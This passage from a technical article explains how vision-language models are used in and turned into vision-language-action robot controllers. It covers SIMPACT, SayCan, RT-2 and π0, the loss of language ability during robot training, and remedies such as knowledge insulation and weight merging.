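The quality of the predictions matters. When Xu and colleagues had general-purpose VLMs predict the outcomes of their own proposed actions, the models usually performed worse. On the collision puzzle, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from 31% to 26%. A small network trained to predict outcomes in these puzzles raised the success rate of the team's own model from 43% to 46%. The general-purpose VLMs evidently could not predict physical events reliably enough to plan with, which is a reason either to train them on outcomes or to give them a simulator that calculates the outcomes.

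A simulator still needs values for the physical properties of the objects it simulates. In SIMPACT, the VLM estimates each object's mass, friction and centre of mass from its appearance and general knowledge. Whether a bad estimate matters depends on the task. To slide a carton of mass m slowly across a table, the robot has to push with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient. If it pushes at height h, the push tends to tip the carton with a turning force of μmgh, while the carton's weight resists with mgw/2, where w is its width in the direction of the push. The carton tips over if μh is greater than w/2. Mass cancels out, so a bad estimate of mass does not affect whether the simulated carton tips, but a bad estimate of friction can. A carton 7 centimetres wide will slide when pushed 10 centimetres up if μ is 0.3, but tip over if μ is 0.5.

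The robot can therefore use the simulator to work out how to push the carton safely even if the VLM has guessed its mass wrongly, but not to decide whether to call the carton "heavy". A thousand simulations with a mass of 300 grams would show in detail how a 300-gram carton behaves, without providing any evidence that this one weighs 300 grams. To check its weight, the robot would have to push or lift the real carton and compare the measured force with the force the simulator predicts.

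## How training for robot control changes a model's language and understanding

The VLM in SIMPACT helped to control a robot without any change to its weights. Turning a VLM into a VLA does change them. If the robot recordings used for this teach a model about the physical world, the VLA might answer questions about objects better than the VLM it started as. In most tests it answers worse, and some VLAs can no longer answer questions at all. (Since most VLAs copy demonstrations, even a clear gain would show the value of data about actions, not of acting.)

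### From SayCan to today's VLAs

Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model to choose among skills that a robot already had, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a sensible next step, and a separate network estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at it from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. For example, if no sponge is in reach, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 from the language model but 0.1 from the other network, for a product of 0.06. SayCan would instead run "find a sponge" if it got 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27.

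PaLM-E (2023), also from Google, was a language model that received camera images and the robot's sensor readings along with text. It produced only text, and other controllers moved the robot. Training it on robot data mixed with ordinary images and text made it better at the robot tasks than training it on robot data alone. The smallest version lost much of its skill at producing text during training, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, lost little.

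RT-2 (2023) removed the separate controllers. Google's researchers rounded each component of a movement to one of 256 values and represented each value by a token. They kept web images and text in the training data. RT-2 could then follow instructions about things that never appeared in its robot data. For example, it could move a drink can to a photograph of a named celebrity.

Producing movements token by token is slow. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that π0-FAST, a VLA of this kind, needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Many developers therefore prefer the design with a second, smaller network, or action module, which works from the VLM's internal state. In a common method called flow matching, the training program mixes the recorded movement *a* with random noise ω:

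x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The action module receives x, a mix of the recorded movement a and noise ω, and learns to output ω − a. If the movement is 4 centimetres, the noise is 10 and τ is 0.5, the module receives 7 and should output 6. In use, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the estimated difference in small steps. π0, which works this way, can replan about 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST.

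### Why knowledge flows mostly from the web to the robot

Robot data is scarce. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 episodes for RT-2's predecessor, and that two of the big pooled collections hold about a million each. VLMs learn from far more images and text, and much of what they learn carries over to control. Examples include Tactile-VLA's sensible response to "gently", a word absent from its demonstrations, and the success of Li and colleagues' SALT tokenizer.

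*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three versions of π0 that learned LIBERO tasks one after another, with some stored examples of earlier tasks mixed in. The version that started from random weights averaged 65.5% success, and the version that started from a VLM averaged 89.9%. A third version, which had also trained on a large collection of robot recordings, averaged 86.3%. On these tasks, at least, the whole benefit came from pretraining on images and text.

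There is still reason to expect training for robot control to teach a model something about the physical world. *Position* (2026) points out that a VLM's usual training on still images leaves out hidden properties such as mass and friction. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told *Scientific American* that a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, whereas scrambling eggs "requires you to understand the world" (Rogers, 2026, *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*). But many robot recordings contain no force measurements, so a heavy load may leave only a faint clue, such as an arm that lags behind its commands.

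### What robot training does to a VLM

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion weights, on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. The model scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% after training on robot recordings alone.

POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, which it could do without losing all knowledge of what the objects look like. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a technical report on a VLA that Xiaomi built from the same VLM, describes the same collapse. A version trained without image-and-text data scored zero on ten benchmarks, including multiple-choice ones where guessing would have earned some points.

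Some knowledge seems to survive robot-control training. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, asked π0.5 to describe scenes and got relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", but no coherent description.

#### How the damage happens

The links between images and text are stored in the same weights that now have to produce movements. When the training data consists only of robot recordings, the loss counts only errors in movement, so a change that slightly improves a movement lowers the loss even if it ruins a caption. This can do great damage even in a model without a separate action module. Aissi and colleagues found that π0-FAST, which has no such module, scored only 9.9% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, while PaliGemma, the VLM it was built from, scored 53.8%.

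An action module may further harm a VLM's language and understanding, because the module's weights start out random. The training algorithm calculates corrections to the VLM's weights, called gradients, by tracing the error in the movement back through the action module, so the gradients depend at first on those random weights. Driess and colleagues found that the π0 design learned slowly and followed instructions poorly, presumably because of these gradients. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead.

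The recordings themselves also give a model little reason to use words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, note that a recording with *T* frames contains *T* pictures and *T* movements but only one instruction. Ten seconds at 20 frames a second would give a network 200 pictures to tell apart and a single sentence. The repetition would matter less if the network needed the sentence to find the right movement, but often it doesn't. *LangForce* expresses the problem with mutual information:

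I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, *a* the movement and *v* the picture. Given the picture, the instruction and the movement can share no more information than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", that uncertainty is zero, and a network can ignore the words without predicting movements less accurately. If ten instructions are equally common in the same scene, the uncertainty is 3.3 bits.

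The robots' results fit this. Models trained without instructions succeeded 86 to 99.6% of the time on three groups of LIBERO tasks in which the scene alone showed which task to do. In the fourth group, where the same objects could be used for several tasks, these models succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a model trained with instructions.

Withholding images at the start of training may help. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a first training stage in which the action module learned movements from text alone. In one comparison, this led to a score of 60.4%, against 57.6% when images were included, probably because the module could rely on the images instead of the words.

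Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested which changes in wording affect the action module. They altered instructions to the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, then copied the internal activity produced by the original instruction into one layer at a time. If the predicted movement improved, that layer was carrying information that the alteration had changed. Both models responded strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They responded comparatively little to a synonym or to the name of an object that wasn't there. A person would also treat a synonym as the same request, but would notice if asked for an absent object. The test shows that words still influence these models' movements, but it does not establish that the models interpret the words correctly.

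### Keeping the old abilities

The obvious remedy is joint training, which means continuing to train the model on images and text while it learns from robot recordings. Studies disagree about whether this works. Yu and colleagues mixed equal amounts of robot data and general questions about pictures, and the model's scores still fell steeply. Xiaomi's team used only one image-and-text example for every six robot examples, and their model kept most of the VLM's abilities. The table gives some of their results, along with those of two other VLAs also trained on images and text. ERQA is a set of questions about scenes and tasks that a robot might face.

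| Model | POPE | Science questions | Charts | ERQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before robot training | 89.7 | 92.7 | 76.8 | 40.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, joint training | 88.5 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 40.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, robot data only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6 | 91.1 | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| π0.5 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Xiaomi's team says its model trails the original VLM slightly on most general benchmarks. It lost an average of about 6 points across the nine benchmarks other than ERQA, but nearly 18 on charts. The team measured these scores before the last stage of training, which adapts the model to a particular robot using only that robot's recordings, so the version that folds towels may have lost a good deal more of the VLM's general ability.

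Both groups started from Qwen3-VL-4B, so the choice of VLM cannot explain why they disagree. The share of image-and-text data cannot explain it either, because that share was larger in the experiment that failed. Xiaomi's data was unusually large and varied, with more than 80 million examples, and many of its questions were about pictures taken by robots. The more interesting difference is that Xiaomi's team first taught the VLM to predict movements through a simpler output, then froze it while training the action module, so the module's gradients did not reach the VLM at this stage.

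#### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues had proposed a similar separation in 2025 under the name knowledge insulation. The VLM learns to predict words and movement tokens, while an action module learns the same movements as continuous numbers:

L = L_tokens + α · average of ‖(ω − a) − f(x, sg[h])‖²

L_tokens is the usual next-token prediction loss, *f* is the action module and *h* is the VLM's internal state. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats *h* as fixed, so errors in the action module change only the action module. The VLM still learns about movement, but only from the tokens. Driess and colleagues also keep general image-and-text data in the training mixture. *LabVLA* (2026) uses the method for laboratory robots, to stop the action module from weakening the VLM's recognition of rare instruments.

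Freezing the VLM from the start would protect it completely, but when Driess and colleagues tried this, the robot's performance was 0%. A VLM that has never trained on robot data evidently doesn't represent what an action module needs. Xiaomi's VLM could be frozen because it had already learned to predict movements.

The conflicting results make sense if a VLM needs both image-and-text data and protection from the action module. Xiaomi's robot-only version, which had protection but no image-and-text data, scored zero. Yu and colleagues' model had such data but was apparently unprotected. π0.5's developers also trained it on images and text before attaching an action module and training the two together. This explanation is a guess because the models differ in many other ways, and an experiment that varied the two factors separately could easily prove it wrong.

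The kind of image-and-text data probably matters too. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) recommends using captions to preserve a VLM's broad links between images and words, and questions asking where an object is to preserve finer ones.

A model also retains old robot skills better when it keeps practising them. When π0 learned LIBERO tasks in sequence, training only on each new task lowered its success on earlier tasks in one group by an average of 70 percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that protected GPT-Neo's knowledge of ordinary text, only reduced the drop to 61 points. Mixing in stored examples of the earlier tasks eliminated the drop.

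#### A frozen copy and a merged model

TwinBrainVLA keeps two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot while drawing on the frozen copy's internal state at every layer. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 64.5%. A single VLM of twice the size reached only 56.3%, so the extra weights alone do not explain the gain. Training both copies lowered success to 58.8%. Preserving the VLM's knowledge therefore seems to help the robot, but this design cannot show that robot data helps the VLM, since the frozen copy learns nothing.

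Aissi and colleagues tried to repair a VLA after the damage was done. For each layer, they subtracted the VLM's weights from the VLA's to get the change Δ that robot training had made. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Δ into simpler components Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, which add up to the whole. The merged layer is

θ_merged = θ_VLM + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

where each α lies between 0 and 1. Setting every α to 0 gives back the VLM, and setting every α to 1 gives back the VLA. The researchers trained only the α values, using robot movements predicted by the VLA and captions written by the VLM.

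| Model | Questions about photographs | Robot success, three LIBERO groups |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (the VLM) | 53.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| π0.5 (the VLA) | 8.2 | 88.0 / 90.0 / 96.0 |
| One learned α per layer | 38.2 | 6.2 / 2.9 / 3.7 |
| One learned α per component | 48.7 | 89.3 / 88.1 / 93.3 |

The merged model recovered most of the lost ability and kept nearly all of the robot skill. A single α for a whole layer was too crude, which suggests that robot training changes a layer in several ways, only some of which are needed for movement. The robot tests and the data for setting the α values both came from LIBERO, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

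### Whether action data adds any understanding

If a model answers questions as well after robot training as it did before, it has kept its old abilities. To show that it also learned something new about the world from actions, researchers have to compare it with a model trained on the same images and text but no actions.

Xiaomi's joint training raised the ERQA score from 40.0% to 40.8%, a difference of three questions on this 400-question test. Xiaomi's team attributes the gain to questions and descriptions derived from robot recordings, which gave the model practice with pictures from a robot's point of view. They did not test a model trained on those questions and descriptions but not on robot movements.

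*Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) comes closest to the necessary comparison. The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter VLM on questions, on robot movements encoded as tokens, or on both. They tested each version on ERIQ, their own set of questions about robot scenes. Then they trained every version on the same 1,200 robot episodes and recorded how often the simulated robot approached the object it was told to pick up.

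| Main training | ERIQ score | Object named directly | Object identified by colour | Object identified by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.64 | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Questions | 82.72 | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| Movements | 0.00 | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| Questions and movements | 80.39 | 78% | 73% | 68% |

Training on questions alone raised the ERIQ score by 24 points, and adding movement data lowered it by 2.3. This small drop may only mean that movements took up training that would otherwise have gone to questions, but there is no sign that movement data improved the model's answers.

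The model trained only on movements answered no ERIQ questions correctly, yet after the final training it approached the right object about twice as often as the model that had practised only on questions. Part of this advantage must come from skill at moving, since an arm that moves badly will miss the right object however well the model processes the instruction. Still, a model can clearly score zero on written questions and have some ability to use words in action. Training on both worked best by a wide margin, so practice at answering questions helped the robot follow instructions. Movement training did not improve the model's answers to questions.

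Aissi and colleagues' merged model also scored below PaliGemma on questions about objects in robot settings, with 32.3% against 44.4% for state, 17.3% against 21.7% for position, and 19.5% against 32.4% for attributes. This is weaker evidence, because training the merged model to reproduce PaliGemma's captions would tend to remove anything new that π0.5 had learned about describing a scene.

Google DeepMind, which has some of the most capable robot models, uses separate models for reasoning and movement. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it fine-tuned its Gemini Robotics 1.5 action model and the accompanying reasoning model on different datasets. In Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, a reasoning model again plans the task and talks to people while a VLA carries out the movements, a division similar to SayCan's. The announcement, Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body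 intelligence to robots*, reports no test of how action data affects the reasoning model's answers. Google DeepMind may have separated the models for speed or convenience, so the separation is not evidence that action data would fail to help.

The questions in these tests are also poorly suited to measuring what action data might teach. ERIQ covers spatial perception, planning, people's intentions and error detection, most of which a model can judge from pictures. If a VLA had learned from a lagging arm that one carton was heavier than another, ERIQ would probably not detect it. A better test would train two copies of a VLM on the same pictures, questions and robot episodes, but for one copy, the researchers would swap the movement records among similar episodes, much as Ma and colleagues swapped the texts of actions. Both copies would get the same amount of practice at predicting movements,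 but only the copy with the correct records could learn how a particular object responded. The researchers would then give both copies new recordings of a robot lifting each of two identical-looking cartons and ask which carton was heavier.
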